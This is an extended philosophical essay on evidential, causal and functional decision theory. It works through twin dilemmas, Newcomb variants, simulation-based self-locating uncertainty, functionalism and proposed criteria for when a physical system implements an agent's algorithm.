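In one twin dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Let r be the agent's credence that her twin will do the same as she does, whichever option she takes. Cooperating is worth 3r to her, and defecting is worth r + 4(1 − r) = 4 − 3r. She should therefore cooperate if r is above 2/3.

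If r is 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.3, so she cooperates. If r is 0.5, the values are 1.5 and 2.5, so she defects. Defecting gains her 1 whatever her twin does, and her twin's cooperation is worth 3 to her. Cooperating is therefore better only if it makes her credence that the twin cooperates more than 1/3 higher than defecting would.

The r in the formula has to be the agent's credence in a match given each option, because she can have a high overall credence in a match even when the evidential theory favors defecting. Suppose she is 95% confident that each of them will cooperate but thinks the two choices are independent. Her overall credence in a match is then 0.905, well above 2/3. But her credence that the twin cooperates is 0.95 whatever she does, so cooperating is worth 2.85 and defecting 3.85.

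An EDT agent needs these numbers, but she doesn't need to decide whether her twin runs the same algorithm. She could agree with MacAskill that there is no fact about that and still cooperate when r is 0.9.

An exercise in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* involves a much looser resemblance. A voter values her candidate's victory at 100, loses 1 by voting, and has a 0.001 chance of deciding the election. Judged by its effects, voting gains her an expected 0.1, which is less than the 1 she loses. But she also thinks that about 1% of the candidate's supporters may go through the same deliberation and reach the same conclusion. Under EDT, she should vote if her credence in victory is more than one percentage point higher given that she votes than given that she doesn't. That difference may be hard to estimate, but she doesn't have to sort the other supporters into those who compute her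 function and those who don't.

### Which proposition she conditions on

An EDT agent still has to choose the proposition that represents her act. Suppose each player in the twin dilemma presses a button, and one press in ten registers as the opposite of what the player decided. The agent is 70% confident that her twin's decision matches her own. Before she conditions on anything, she thinks she is equally likely to be in room 1 or room 2, and equally likely to decide to cooperate or to defect. She might then take any of three propositions as her option of cooperating, each with a counterpart for defecting.

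| Proposition | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I cooperate" (her press registers that way) | 1.88 | 2.12 | Defects |
| "My decision is to cooperate" | 2.08 | 1.92 | Cooperates |
| "The person in room 1 cooperates" | 2.63 | 1.37 | Cooperates |

If she decides to cooperate, her credence that her twin's press registers as cooperation is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. That is worth 3 × 0.66 = 1.98 to her, and the one-in-ten chance that her own press registers as defection adds 0.1, for 2.08 in total. What her button registers is weaker evidence about the twin than her decision is, because she may have intended the opposite. Her credence that the twin's press registers as cooperation is therefore 0.628 given that hers registers as cooperation and 0.372 given that hers registers as defection. The difference is less than a third, so she defects.

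The agent's choice varies between rows even though the physics and her credences are the same in every row, so EDT has an act-identification problem too. This didn't happen in the scanner case, where the command and the hand movement were equally good evidence about the contents of the box.

But the proposition about the agent's decision is easier to defend as an option than the others. Schwarz considers the principle that a proposition can be an option only if the agent could rationally become certain of it just by making a decision. She can't become certain just by deciding that her press will register correctly, or that the person in room 1 will cooperate, since that person may be her twin. The value in the last row is high partly because of the cases where she is in room 2, in which the proposition is only good news about the other player and gives her no reason to do anything. That leaves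 the proposition about her decision, so she cooperates. Schwarz doubts that people can be completely certain even of what they have decided, which is one reason to prefer tags to ordinary descriptions.

The three propositions give her different values only because the buttons are unreliable and she doesn't know which room she is in. If she knew that she was in room 1 and that her button always worked, she would be certain that all three were true or all three were false, so they would give her the same values.

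### What she knows about herself

Correlations between an agent's act and the rest of the world can disappear as she learns more about herself. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a version of the smoking lesion problem in which a gene replaces the lesion. The agent assigns a value of 1 to smoking and −10 to cancer. Her credence that she will get cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she doesn't. Smoking therefore has an expected value of −7 and not smoking −2, so she doesn't smoke.

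Defenders of EDT answer with the *tickle defence*. If the gene leads people to smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, the agent can notice whether she has that desire. Once she has noticed it, acting on it gives her no further evidence about the gene. If her credence in cancer is now 0.8 whatever she does, smoking is worth −7 and not smoking −8, so she smokes. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price have argued that a medical case in which EDT still went wrong would have to be highly unusual, and Schwarz finds this convincing in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

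The same reasoning applies to a predictor that MacAskill describes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Scots tend to one-box, the English tend to two-box, and the predictor goes only by nationality. A Scottish agent who knows all this knows before she chooses that the predictor expected her to one-box. Her choice gives her no further evidence about the opaque box, so under EDT she takes both boxes. If she had been adopted and didn't know where she came from, one-boxing would be evidence that she was Scottish. With prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, even weak evidence could be enough to make her take one box.

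If introspection always worked like this, EDT agents would defect against their twins. Suppose an agent notices that she is inclined to cooperate, and this makes her 90% confident that her twin will cooperate, whatever she goes on to do. Cooperating is then worth 2.7 and defecting 3.7. But if she defects after noticing the inclination, her twin may well have done the same, and in that case her final choice is still evidence about her twin's.

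Philosophers disagree about whether deliberation eventually removes such correlations. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger studies models in which an agent's credences change as she deliberates about Newcomb's problem. Other philosophers have used such models to argue against the tickle defence. Huttegger argues that the defence works for some deliberative processes, if we understand rational deliberation properly, but calls the proposal modest.

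EDT's advice is sensitive to self-knowledge, which can have odd results. According to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, an EDT agent facing Newcomb's problem would pay the predictor £500 not to reveal what is in the opaque box. If she saw the contents, she would take both boxes whatever they were, and she expects people who do that to find the opaque box empty.

But none of this is relabelling. The Scottish agent and the adopted one have different evidence, so it is no surprise that they choose differently. An observer may not know whether an agent's credence in a match is 0.9 or has fallen to 0.5 during deliberation, but there the observer is ignorant of a fact about her state of mind. It isn't clear what fact about the vane would be at issue in choosing a label for it.

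### Options she is sure she won't take

An agent can also know too much about her own choice, as Demski's program does when it proves that it will one-box. The usual formula for a conditional credence divides by the agent's credence in the option, so it gives no value for an option she is certain she won't take.

Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that a deliberating agent shouldn't have any credences about which option she will choose, a view Levi defends in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. If they are right, the formula would fail for an EDT agent in every decision.

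In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek argues that they are wrong. A diner who is still choosing a wine can sensibly think she is more likely to have the red than to have the red followed by port, and much less likely to drink a shot of petrol than to do either. She may know how she chose on similar evenings, and she can feel which way she is leaning. Hájek also points out that someone might know a lot about a certain agent, form credences about what the agent will do, and then discover that she is the agent. It would be strange if the discovery made her credences vanish.

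Hájek has a further answer, which also covers options with credence zero. He argues in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003) that the formula doesn't define conditional probability, a notion people had long before mathematicians wrote the formula down. Suppose a machine picks a real number at random between 0 and 1. The probability that it picks exactly 0.3 is zero, yet the probability that the number is below 0.5, given that it is 0.3, is obviously 1. Hájek concludes that we should treat conditional probability as basic and use the formula only where it applies. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, presents this as a serious alternative to the usual definition.

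Schwarz relies on this answer in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that if an EDT agent is certain that she will do something, EDT requires her to do it. Schwarz guesses that they assumed that an option with credence zero has an undefined value and that any number is greater than an undefined value. Hájek disputes the first assumption, and Schwarz can't see why anyone would find the second plausible.

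But treating conditional credences as basic gives the agent more freedom. Suppose she is certain that she will one-box in Newcomb's problem. Her other credences then put no limit on her credence that the opaque box is full given that she takes both. If that credence is 0.01, two-boxing is worth $11,000. If it is 0.99, two-boxing is worth $991,000, which is $1,000 more than one-boxing. The predictor's record with people who took both boxes gives her good reason to use the lower credence, but the rules of probability don't require her to.

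A tiny credence can cause as much trouble as a credence of zero. Suppose a robot is certain its program will output "one-box" but thinks there is a one in a million chance that an electrical fault will make its arm take both boxes. The usual formula now applies. But the arm will take both boxes only if there is a fault, and the predictor studied the program, not the wiring. The robot's credence that the opaque box is full therefore stays at 0.99 if the arm takes both boxes, which makes the expected payoff of taking both $1,000 higher. Schwarz's muscle fluctuation caused the same difficulty for Pearl's interventions, and the remedy is again to evaluate the robot's decision and not the movement of its arm. But the decision to take both boxes has credence zero, so this remedy also requires Hájek's answer.

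Even that may not help a program that can *prove* what it will output. Hájek's examples involve things that could happen, but if a program has proved that its code outputs "one-box", supposing that the same code outputs "two-box" is like supposing that a false sum is true. Demski thinks that EDT faces this problem too, unless someone can show that a computable agent would never be in that position. One way to avoid the problem is to build the program so that, if it ever proves it will take a certain option, it takes a different one. Such a program can't prove which option it will take, if it proves only truths.

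The parity reply is therefore right that an EDT agent may have to reason about counterpossibles. But this problem is separate from implementation, because a program with a complete list of what computes what would still need a way to suppose that its own code had a different output.

### Where the credences come from

The most promising version of the parity reply for EDT concerns where r comes from. Someone facing her twin cannot determine r from the situation. Hájek mentions two kinds of evidence about what a person will choose: her own past choices in similar situations, and the choices of similar people. To use the second, she has to decide who counts as similar.

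Suppose 90% of the psychological twins on record made matching choices, but pairs of players who had both studied decision theory matched only half the time. The agent and her twin have both studied it, and the records include no such twins. If she goes by the record of twins, r is 0.9 and she cooperates, but if she goes by the record of players who had studied decision theory, r is 0.5 and she defects. Deciding which group to go by is the *reference class problem*. She can try to work out which similarity matters more, but how she does that depends on her prior credences, the ones she had before she saw the records.

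Goodman's "grue" makes the difficulty more general. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Nobody expects emeralds examined after the cut-off date to be blue, although the observations fit both descriptions equally well. Similarly, the record of twins fits the hypothesis that twins match 90% of the time and the hypothesis that they match 90% of the time until yesterday and 10% of the time from today equally well. Only the agent's prior credences can make her prefer the first hypothesis. If she accepted the second, r would be 0.1, so cooperating would be worth 0.3 and defecting 3.7.

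The two hypotheses about twins predict different things for today, and one of them is wrong. The twins' choices will be evidence of which it is, even if someone can then invent a third hypothesis that predicts a change tomorrow. An agent who wonders which hypothesis is true is therefore uncertain in the ordinary way, and it makes sense for her to have credences about it. The choice between labels on the vane looks very similar, since both labels fit everything observed so far and the agent's choice depends on which she adopts, but the two labels imply the same thing about everything the vane will ever do.

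Redescription alone can reverse an EDT agent's ranking in one way. If she has no evidence about the other player, she might follow the principle of indifference and give equal credence to every possibility she can list. If she lists "we choose alike" and "we choose differently", r is 0.5 and she defects. If she instead lists three ways of choosing alike (from shared reasoning, from shared habits and by coincidence) and one way of choosing differently, r is 0.75. Cooperating is then worth 2.25 and defecting 1.75, so she cooperates.

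But EDT doesn't require anyone to follow this principle. Many philosophers think that paradoxes of this kind refute the principle, although Hájek notes that they still rely on it in puzzles where the possibilities are clearly symmetrical. The principle also causes the same trouble outside EDT. A CDT agent who followed it when deciding whether to carry an umbrella would give rain a credence of 1/2 if she listed "rain" and "no rain", and 2/3 if she listed "drizzle", "downpour" and "no rain".

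An agent may also have no precise value for r. Hájek describes representing such an agent by all the probability functions compatible with her state of mind, instead of just one. If those functions put r anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8, defecting comes out ahead by 0.4 at the low end and cooperating by 0.8 at the high end, so EDT gives her no definite ranking. This is real indeterminacy, and a defender of FDT can fairly point to it. But it arises only when the range includes the threshold of 2/3, and more evidence about twins would usually narrow the range.

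We could conclude that EDT escapes the objection, because every decision theory's advice depends on the agent's credences. The CDT agent needs a credence about whether it will rain, and the FDT agent needs one about how reliable the predictor is. If gerrymandered priors were a reason to reject EDT, they would be a reason to reject CDT and FDT too.

The opposing view is that EDT only moves the arbitrariness from the labels to the prior. This is partly right, because EDT agents rely on their credences for more than CDT agents do. Suppose someone has the strange prior that the vane is 90% likely to point north if she drinks tea and 10% likely if she drinks coffee, although she is certain that neither drink affects it. If she follows EDT, tea is worth 95 and coffee 18, so she drinks tea. If she follows CDT, she ignores the correlation, and coffee is still better by 3. A bad prior about correlations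 can therefore mislead an EDT agent when it wouldn't mislead a CDT agent. But she can discover this mistake. If she recorded her drinks and the vane's direction for a year, she would probably find no correlation, and she would go back to coffee unless her prior was extremely resistant to evidence.

The relabelling test kept both agents' credences fixed. The FDT agent was as sure as the EDT agent that the vane was equally likely to point north with either drink, and her choice still depended on the label. This answers a defender of FDT who might complain that the test favours EDT by fixing the agent's credences, which are all that EDT needs.

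## Copies and simulations of the agent

The EDT agent with the unreliable button didn't know whether she was in room 1 or room 2. Philosophers call this *self-locating uncertainty*, because someone could know exactly how the world is arranged and still not know which person in it she is. The parity reply's best case against CDT uses the same kind of uncertainty, since a CDT agent may not know whether she is the person standing in front of the boxes or a simulation the predictor is running to find out what that person will do.

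Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box if and only if its simulation takes one box. The simulation has the agent's memories, sees the same two boxes and reasons as she does, so nothing in her experience tells her which of the two she is. If she is the simulation, the predictor hasn't filled the box yet, and her choice causes it to do so or not. Let p be her credence that she is the simulation, and suppose that in either case she wants the real chooser to get as much money as possible. If she is the simulation, one-boxing gains the chooser $1,000,000. If she is the chooser, two-boxing gains $1,000. A CDT agent therefore takes one box if

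p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000,

which holds when p is above 1/1,001, or just under 0.001. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, do the sum for a credence of 0.5, which puts one-boxing ahead by $499,500.

She is still following ordinary CDT, but she needs to know whether the simulation counts as an instance of her, because that determines whether p may be above zero. Until now, only FDT agents had to answer that question.

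Neal points out that this uncertainty arguably breaks the rules of Newcomb's problem, since the agent can no longer be sure the predictor filled the boxes before she chose. Neal also finds it strange that philosophers have so rarely noticed the uncertainty. David Lewis wrote in 1979 that the best way to predict someone would be to make a replica, perhaps atom for atom, and see what it does, but he didn't ask how the chooser could know she wasn't the replica.

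### How much credence to give the simulation

Many predictors don't simulate anyone. Neal thinks a predictor could do fairly well using ordinary facts about people, such as their age and education. An agent facing such a predictor wouldn't wonder whether she was a simulation, so p is zero and a CDT agent takes both boxes. But Neal argues that to be right 99.99% of the time, a predictor would have to follow the agent's thoughts in detail, because her choice might depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or her pencil breaks during a calculation. According to *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), predicting a person reliably is "you-complete", meaning that it requires a simulation so detailed that it amounts to another copy of the person. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* accepts that a predictor might be accurate without explicitly simulating the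 agent, but suggests that any accurate enough model of a conscious agent would itself be conscious.

Even when there is a simulation, people disagree about p, the agent's credence that it is the simulation. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that is 75% accurate because it tosses a coin. After heads, it fills the opaque box at random. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. *Halfing* gives each side of the coin a credence of 1/2 and divides the tails half equally between the chooser and the simulation, so p is 1/4. *Thirding* gives equal credence to being the chooser after heads, the chooser after tails and the simulation, so p is 1/3. Philosophers have the same dispute over the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake someone once or twice depending on a coin toss, and she doesn't remember any earlier waking.

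With $1,000,000 at stake, the agent takes one box under both halfing and thirding. But if the opaque box can hold only $2,500, one-boxing is worth $125 less than two-boxing under halfing and about $167 more under thirding. A CDT agent's choice can therefore depend on a dispute that no further physical fact about the predictor would settle.

An FDT agent doesn't have this difficulty, because she supposes that the chooser and the simulation change together. She values one-boxing at 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875 and two-boxing at $1,625 without asking which of them she is. Cooper and colleagues likewise say that an agent who might be the simulation can affect either the prediction or her own physical act, but not both, whereas in theories like FDT her decision affects both.

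### When the agent might be the vane

Under liberal implementation, the agent might also be something other than a simulation, such as a weather vane. In the weather-vane case, coffee is worth 3 more to her than tea, and a vane pointing north is worth 100. Suppose the vane counts as running the computation that makes her who she is, with north standing for "tea". Then she can't rule out that she is the vane. Let q be her credence that she is, and suppose she values what the drinker gets.

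If she is the vane, choosing tea makes the vane point north and causes the 100. If she is the drinker, coffee is better by 3. As a CDT agent, she therefore chooses tea if 100q > 3(1 − q), which holds when q, her probability of being the vane, is above 3/103 (about 0.03). If north stands for "coffee" instead, choosing coffee as the vane causes the 100, so coffee is better whatever q is.

| Credence that she is the vane | North labelled "tea" | North labelled "coffee" |
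|---|---|---|
| 0 | Coffee, by 3 | Coffee, by 3 |
| 0.02 | Coffee, by 0.94 | Coffee, by 4.94 |
| 0.1 | Tea, by 7.3 | Coffee, by 12.7 |
| 0.5 | Tea, by 48.5 | Coffee, by 51.5 |

In the last two rows, changing the label reverses a CDT agent's choice, even though the physics and her credences about which way the vane points stay the same. The parity reply depends on this result. A causal theorist has the same problem as an FDT agent if she accepts liberal implementation and thinks that anything running the right computation is her.

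She can limit the problem by favouring neither label. If she thinks she is equally likely to be the vane under each labelling, the two possibilities cancel out and coffee is better by 3(1 − q).

She also avoids the problem under Cooper and colleagues' own theory, although the theory at first seems to invite it. They suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that behaves as she does, even if it isn't a simulation, and they allow for copies whose options have different labels from hers. But they also require her beliefs about what she might be to fit how she thinks the other thing's behaviour would vary with her *policy*, the probabilities with which she would choose each option. The vane is equally likely to point north whatever her policy is. So she has coffee, because she must either give no credence to being the vane or accept that, if she is the vane, her choice makes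 no difference to where it points.

A traditional causal theorist may not like this protection, because it gives up much of what separated CDT from EDT. Cooper and colleagues want CDT to allow the policies that an evidential theorist would have chosen in advance, and they base the agent's beliefs about where she is on correlations. This avoids having to say which systems compute which functions.

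### Instances that affect nothing

Under liberal implementation, the agent might also be any pebble on a beach. This makes little difference to her choice, because most pebbles affect nothing she cares about. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem she might be the chooser, the simulation or any of 998 pebbles, and gives each a credence of 0.001. Her choice doesn't matter if she is a pebble, so one-boxing is ahead by 0.001 × $1,000,000 − 0.001 × $1,000 = $999. Without the pebbles, and with a credence of 0.5 in each of the other two, it would be ahead by $499,500. She takes one box in both cases, because her choice depends on how likely she is to be the simulation compared with the chooser, and the pebbles reduce both credences in the same proportion.

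Cooper and colleagues prove a more general result. If we can model part of the agent's surroundings as running a certain number of simulations of her, we can also model it as running one more and ignoring the result, and CDT allows exactly the same policies in both models.

Their proof relies on a general form of thirding, and idle instances can matter to someone who prefers halfing. Suppose the coin-tossing predictor runs a second simulation after tails and ignores it. With thirding, the agent is still half as likely to be the simulation that counts as to be the chooser. With halfing, she splits the probability of tails three ways instead of two, so that ratio falls from one third to one quarter. If the opaque box can hold $3,500, she takes one box without the idle simulation and both boxes with it.

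Idle instances aren't a problem for an FDT agent either, because supposing that they change makes no difference to anything she values. MacAskill's charge of excess therefore counts against FDT only when an instance affects something she values, as the vane does and his example of the economy would.

### Whether computing is enough for a mind

In the comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski uses self-location to defend FDT. Demski does not object to FDT's needing facts about implementation, because anyone who reasons about which copy she might be needs them too, as does anyone who thinks that minds are computations. Demski thinks that whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations are occurring in it, and that its physical make-up matters only because it determines which computations occur. Demski would have to give up this view if there were no facts about implementation. But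 Demski agrees with MacAskill that a successful account of implementation shouldn't find the agent's algorithm in the US economy, and regards this as one of the main obstacles to producing one.

This is a strong argument against critics who accept *functionalism*, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's states affect one another and respond to inputs, not on what the system is made of. Other critics can reject it. Neal assumes functionalism but explains that someone might avoid it by supposing that a detailed simulation would be a "zombie", something that behaves like a conscious being but experiences nothing. An agent who knows that she is conscious would then know that she isn't the simulation, so her p would be zero. Neal thinks that she should then treat the prediction as she would treat one based on statistics, which for a CDT agent means taking both boxes.

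A critic of the simulation argument can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious. An accurate simulation would reason the same way and also conclude that it was conscious, so this reply may look too easy. But if the simulation is a zombie, nobody is there to make the mistake. A functionalist will answer that an accurate simulation couldn't lack consciousness.

To justify taking both boxes, the agent would have to be very confident that functionalism is false. If she would put p at 1/2 given functionalism and at zero otherwise, she should take one box when her credence in functionalism is above about 0.002. But being unsure which theory of mind is true is not unusual, and she can reject functionalism completely without giving up CDT.

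An FDT agent can't avoid the problem this way, because something can count as an instance of her function without being conscious. Even if she were certain that the simulation is a zombie and that weather vanes have no minds, she would still need to know whether they compute her function.

Learning which things have minds might not tell her which things compute her choice. A predictor might compute her choice between the boxes without running anything as rich as her whole mind. Similarly, a vane with two positions could more plausibly compute a choice between two drinks than have her childhood memories. Demski is right that many people need some facts about implementation, but FDT may need more of them than a theory of mind does.

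### Whose payoff the agent cares about

So far the agent has wanted the real chooser to do well even if she is the simulation. The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* makes the same assumption and admits that the argument may fail there. An *indexically selfish* agent cares only about what she herself gets, whoever she turns out to be. If she is the simulation, she gets no money whatever she does. If she is the chooser, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. As a CDT agent, she therefore takes both boxes unless she is certain that she is the simulation. She also chooses coffee however we label the vane, since a vane gets neither a drink nor a reward.

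Wei Dai, who proposed a relative of FDT called updateless decision theory (UDT), discusses this kind of selfishness in the comments on MacAskill's essay, in connection with MacAskill's Bomb case. In that case, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The Right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The Left box is free but holds a bomb that will burn her to death. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion predictions simulated her and predicted that she would take Right, so it put the bomb in Left. MacAskill says that FDT tells her to take Left, which he considers absurd.

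Dai points out that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw a bomb too, an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is real. If she is indexically selfish, she will take Right, because Left will kill her if she is real, and if she is the simulation, it will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice won't matter to her. UDT can't give her this advice, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is her. An agent who follows UDT in effect cares about her copies as much as herself.

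Another commenter replies that the same selfish agent, before opening her eyes, would have wanted to commit to taking Left. Dai accepts this. But if she made no such commitment, Dai doesn't know how to show that she is wrong to take Right, unless something is wrong with her selfish values.

Dai thinks people plausibly have values of this kind. If so, the simulation argument gives them no reason to take one box, and as CDT agents they don't need to know whether the simulation is an instance of them. But a causal theorist can't rely on selfishness to answer the parity reply in general, because CDT is also supposed to apply to people who care about others.

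### How many minds there are

A causal theorist who accepts functionalism has to divide her credence among the minds she might be, so she needs to know how many there are. Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, argues that functionalism gives the wrong number. Suppose a mind consists of deterministic parts with inputs, outputs and internal states, and we make an exact duplicate of it far away, in matching surroundings. There should now be two minds.

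But we can also pair each part of the original with its duplicate and treat the pair as one part, which counts as broken if its two members ever behave differently. The pairs make up another system with the same organisation and history as the original. If organisation is enough for a mind, this system is a third mind, besides those of the original and the duplicate.

Pruss argues that two widely separated objects can together form one part of a system, since functionalists don't care how a part does its job. When one computer emulates another, for example, it may spread a single part of the original machine across several memory chips. Pruss also builds the paired system gradually. We start with one electronic mind, replace each chip with two that work in unison, and double all the wires. Then we cut the connections between the two sets of chips one at a time, leaving only the shared links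 to the outside world. No single cut seems enough to end the original mind, but after the last one there are two complete copies of it.

A functionalist could insist that there is only one mind as long as the copies think alike, but Pruss finds it absurd that the number of minds today should depend on whether the copies think differently tomorrow. Pruss acknowledges one gap in the argument. If chance plays a part in how a mind works, the paired system's probabilities of moving from state to state differ from the original's, so it isn't a copy.

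The possibility of being the third mind could change what a CDT agent does in the twin dilemma. Suppose the twins are exact duplicates in matching rooms. If the agent is one of them, she gains $1,000 by defecting, whatever the other does. If she is the third mind, her choice moves both bodies, and cooperating earns each of them $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. Even if she counts only one body's winnings, she should cooperate once her credence in being the third mind is above 0.001.

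Few people will believe in the third mind, and Pruss takes it as a reason to reject functionalism. But a causal theorist who remains a functionalist has to explain why the pairs don't make up a mind, which requires a principled limit on which groupings of physical parts implement a computation. FDT's defenders need such a limit too.

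## Whether the rivals' answers are open to functional decision theory

A causal theorist who wants to exclude Pruss's third mind needs a rule about which groupings of physical parts compute anything. If she finds one, FDT's defenders can use it too. Relabelling the weather vane did not affect CDT or EDT, because CDT agents count only suitable variables and EDT agents rely on their own credences. FDT's defenders could also try to borrow these features.

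An answer taken from CDT or EDT is useful to FDT only if it passes four tests. The FDT agent should disregard the vane and drink her coffee. She should still take one box when the predictor has simulated her. Her theory should remain different from EDT, so she should smoke in the smoking lesion problem and take both boxes if the predictor looks only at her genes. Finally, the answer shouldn't have worse drawbacks for FDT than CDT's and EDT's answers have for them.

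### Natural labels

CDT sets aside gerrymandered variables, such as the one that mixed the drink with the weather, so FDT might set aside gerrymandered labels. This works for Putnam's rock, where one label covers the rock's conditions in four separate minutes, and those conditions have nothing else in common. It doesn't work for the vane, because north and south are natural states for a vane, and "tea" is no more natural a name for north than "coffee" is.

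A better version of the idea is to ask how much of the match between two things comes from the label. The one-time pad is a cipher that combines a message with a random key of the same length. With a suitable key, any page of random letters decodes into the first page of *Hamlet*. The play is all in the key, so nobody would conclude that the random page contains *Hamlet*. Similarly, someone who labels the vane after the agent has finished her drink puts the agent's choice into the label.

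By contrast, suppose a simulator has predicted her choices in twenty different problems, each with two options, and all twenty outputs match her choices under a single label fixed beforehand. A machine that picked outputs at random would have about one chance in a million of matching them all. So we might count something as an instance only if a short label, fixed in advance, matches its outputs to the agent's choices, and those choices take far more information to specify than the label does. The vane has two positions and is compared with only one choice, so whether it matches depends entirely on how we label the positions. It therefore isn't an instance under this test, and the agent drinks her coffee.

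But a label's length depends on the language used to state it, and Goodman's "grue" is short in a language that has the word. A predictor could also use a very long key to scramble all the simulation's inputs. The contents of the opaque box would depend on the simulation as much as before, so an FDT agent ought to take one box. But if the key is longer than the record of successful predictions, the rule excludes the simulation and she takes both boxes.

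CDT avoids this problem. When the mixed variable reversed a CDT agent's ranking, she could have exposed the mistake by tossing a coin to choose her drink. When a coin toss couldn't expose the mistake, her ranking stayed the same. A causal theorist therefore never has to decide what counts as natural enough. An FDT agent has no comparable test for a borderline label.

Chalmers's requirement that a machine's causal structure mirror the computation improves on the record of twenty problems because it also covers what the machine would have done in a twenty-first. The vane fails this requirement because, if the coffee were worth only 4 to the agent, she would choose the tea, but the vane would still point wherever the wind pushed it. A simulator that copies her reasoning part by part meets the requirement and a gene doesn't, which keeps FDT distinct from EDT. But the requirement concerns how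 a machine reaches its answers, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want calculators of different designs to count as instances of the same computation. A predictor that always reached the agent's answers by a different program would not be an instance of hers, so she would take both boxes against it. If we relax the requirement so that only inputs and outputs matter, we again have to decide which labels for them are acceptable.

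### Twins in two programming languages

A reader who answered Bentham's Bulldog in 2026 proposed a rule that doesn't mention labels. The agent should assume that her code, run on her current inputs, outputs "one-box". If she can then infer something about the prediction, she should let the prediction vary with her choice. By this standard MacAskill's calculators are linked, because knowing what one displays helps someone work out what the other will display.

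The reader's example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins who are computer programs. The agent is in a red room and her twin is in a blue one. Her program is in the language C. Her twin's is in an invented language, c, which is the same as C except that capital and small letters have changed places. She reasons like this:

1. Suppose that her program outputs "cooperate" in her situation. Some complete record of the computation leads to that output.
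2. If she exchanges "red" and "blue" throughout the record, it is still a correct record of a computation. So the program also cooperates in the blue room, facing a twin in a red one.
3. Translating a program from C into c never changes what it does. So her twin's program cooperates too.
4. The same steps, starting from "defect", show that both defect. Mutual cooperation is better, so she cooperates.

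In the earlier case, where the twins' rooms differed in colour, she needed a reason to change her function's outputs for the two rooms together. The second step gives her one, provided that her program treats the colours alike. The step would fail for a program that always cooperated in red rooms and nowhere else.

The rule also deals with the vane, because supposing that her function outputs "tea" implies nothing about the wind. We can define north as the vane's "tea" state, but she can't learn from that definition which way the vane is pointing. An EDT agent disregards the label for the same reason, so FDT does borrow EDT's answer here.

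Whether FDT stays distinct from EDT depends on which premises the agent may use. Suppose everyone with a certain gene takes both boxes, everyone without it takes one, and the predictor looks only at the gene. If the agent assumes that her program outputs "one-box", she can infer that she lacks the gene and that the opaque box is full. This inference is as strict as the one about the twin. She therefore takes one box, as an EDT agent would.

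The reader who proposed the rule doesn't want it to rely on statistical correlation, so would presumably forbid that premise. We could allow the agent only mathematics and facts about which program each machine runs, which would exclude the gene. But "this machine runs that program" is a claim about implementation, so the agent can't apply the rule to her twin's computer until someone settles how to interpret that claim.

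Game theorists study games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's source code. In Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 version, two programs can cooperate by checking that their code is identical, and later designs allow cooperation between programs whose code differs. The rules of these games specify what counts as the code, so nobody has to interpret a brain or a cloud to find it. An FDT agent who plays one therefore has definite advice about the other program, which is more than her critics concede.

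Relying on proof also brings back the problem of an agent who can prove what she will do, since anything follows from a supposition that contradicts her proof. In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski mentions a toy theory, modal UDT, that handles this by making what is possible for an agent depend on what she can prove. Demski also admits that agents following toy theories of this kind take both boxes more often than the theories' designers would like, for example when the agent can simulate the predictor.

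It also follows that two agents in the same situation can get different advice. An agent who can't prove that translation into c preserves a program's behaviour will treat her twin's choice as unconnected to her own and defect. This seems acceptable, because what an agent can prove is a fact about her, as her credences are, and EDT already gives different advice to people who know different things.

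### An isomorphism the agent can check

In July 2026 a published decision theorist who is sympathetic to FDT proposed a "pragmatic" version of it. It doesn't try to define when two algorithms are the same. Instead, the agent looks for an *isomorphism*, a reversible way of relabelling inputs and outputs that turns one function into another. She proceeds in four steps:

1. She works out what CDT recommends and how much she expects to get from it. This is her baseline.
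2. She searches for isomorphisms that probably hold between her own decision process and other parts of the world.
3. For each one, she finds the way of responding to her inputs that would be best if the other process responded in the matching way. She weights the result by the probability that the isomorphism holds, and assumes that otherwise the world behaves as CDT supposes.
4. If the best of these beats the baseline, she adopts it. If none does, she follows CDT.

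MacAskill's two calculators are isomorphic, since we can map one onto the other by keeping the inputs the same and reversing the sign of the outputs. It doesn't matter what the minus sign means to the foreign calculator's users. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gave much the same answer, using a simulation that outputs its choices in French. The agent compares the pair "one-box" and "une boîte" with the pair "two-box" and "deux boîtes", and prefers the first. The simulation may also weigh more than she does or run at a different speed, but these differences don't affect the payoff.

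An isomorphism doesn't have to cover everything the two processes do. Two calculators can be isomorphic even if their keys differ, and an agent playing against her copy needs to know only that both will cooperate or both will defect. The pragmatic version treats such minimal isomorphisms as often the most useful, but they are also the easiest to find by accident. Anything with two positions, such as the vane, is isomorphic in two ways to a single choice between two options.

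The proposal's second requirement is that the agent must be able to gain by acting on the isomorphism. Its author uses this to dismiss MacAskill's example of the US economy, since nobody has described an isomorphism between the economy and someone's brain that the person could gain from. But the vane would meet the requirement if it were an instance, because a north wind is worth 100 to the agent. The requirement removes only instances that affect nothing she values, which were never a problem. So the search, in which the agent checks whether the isomorphism holds, has to exclude the vane.

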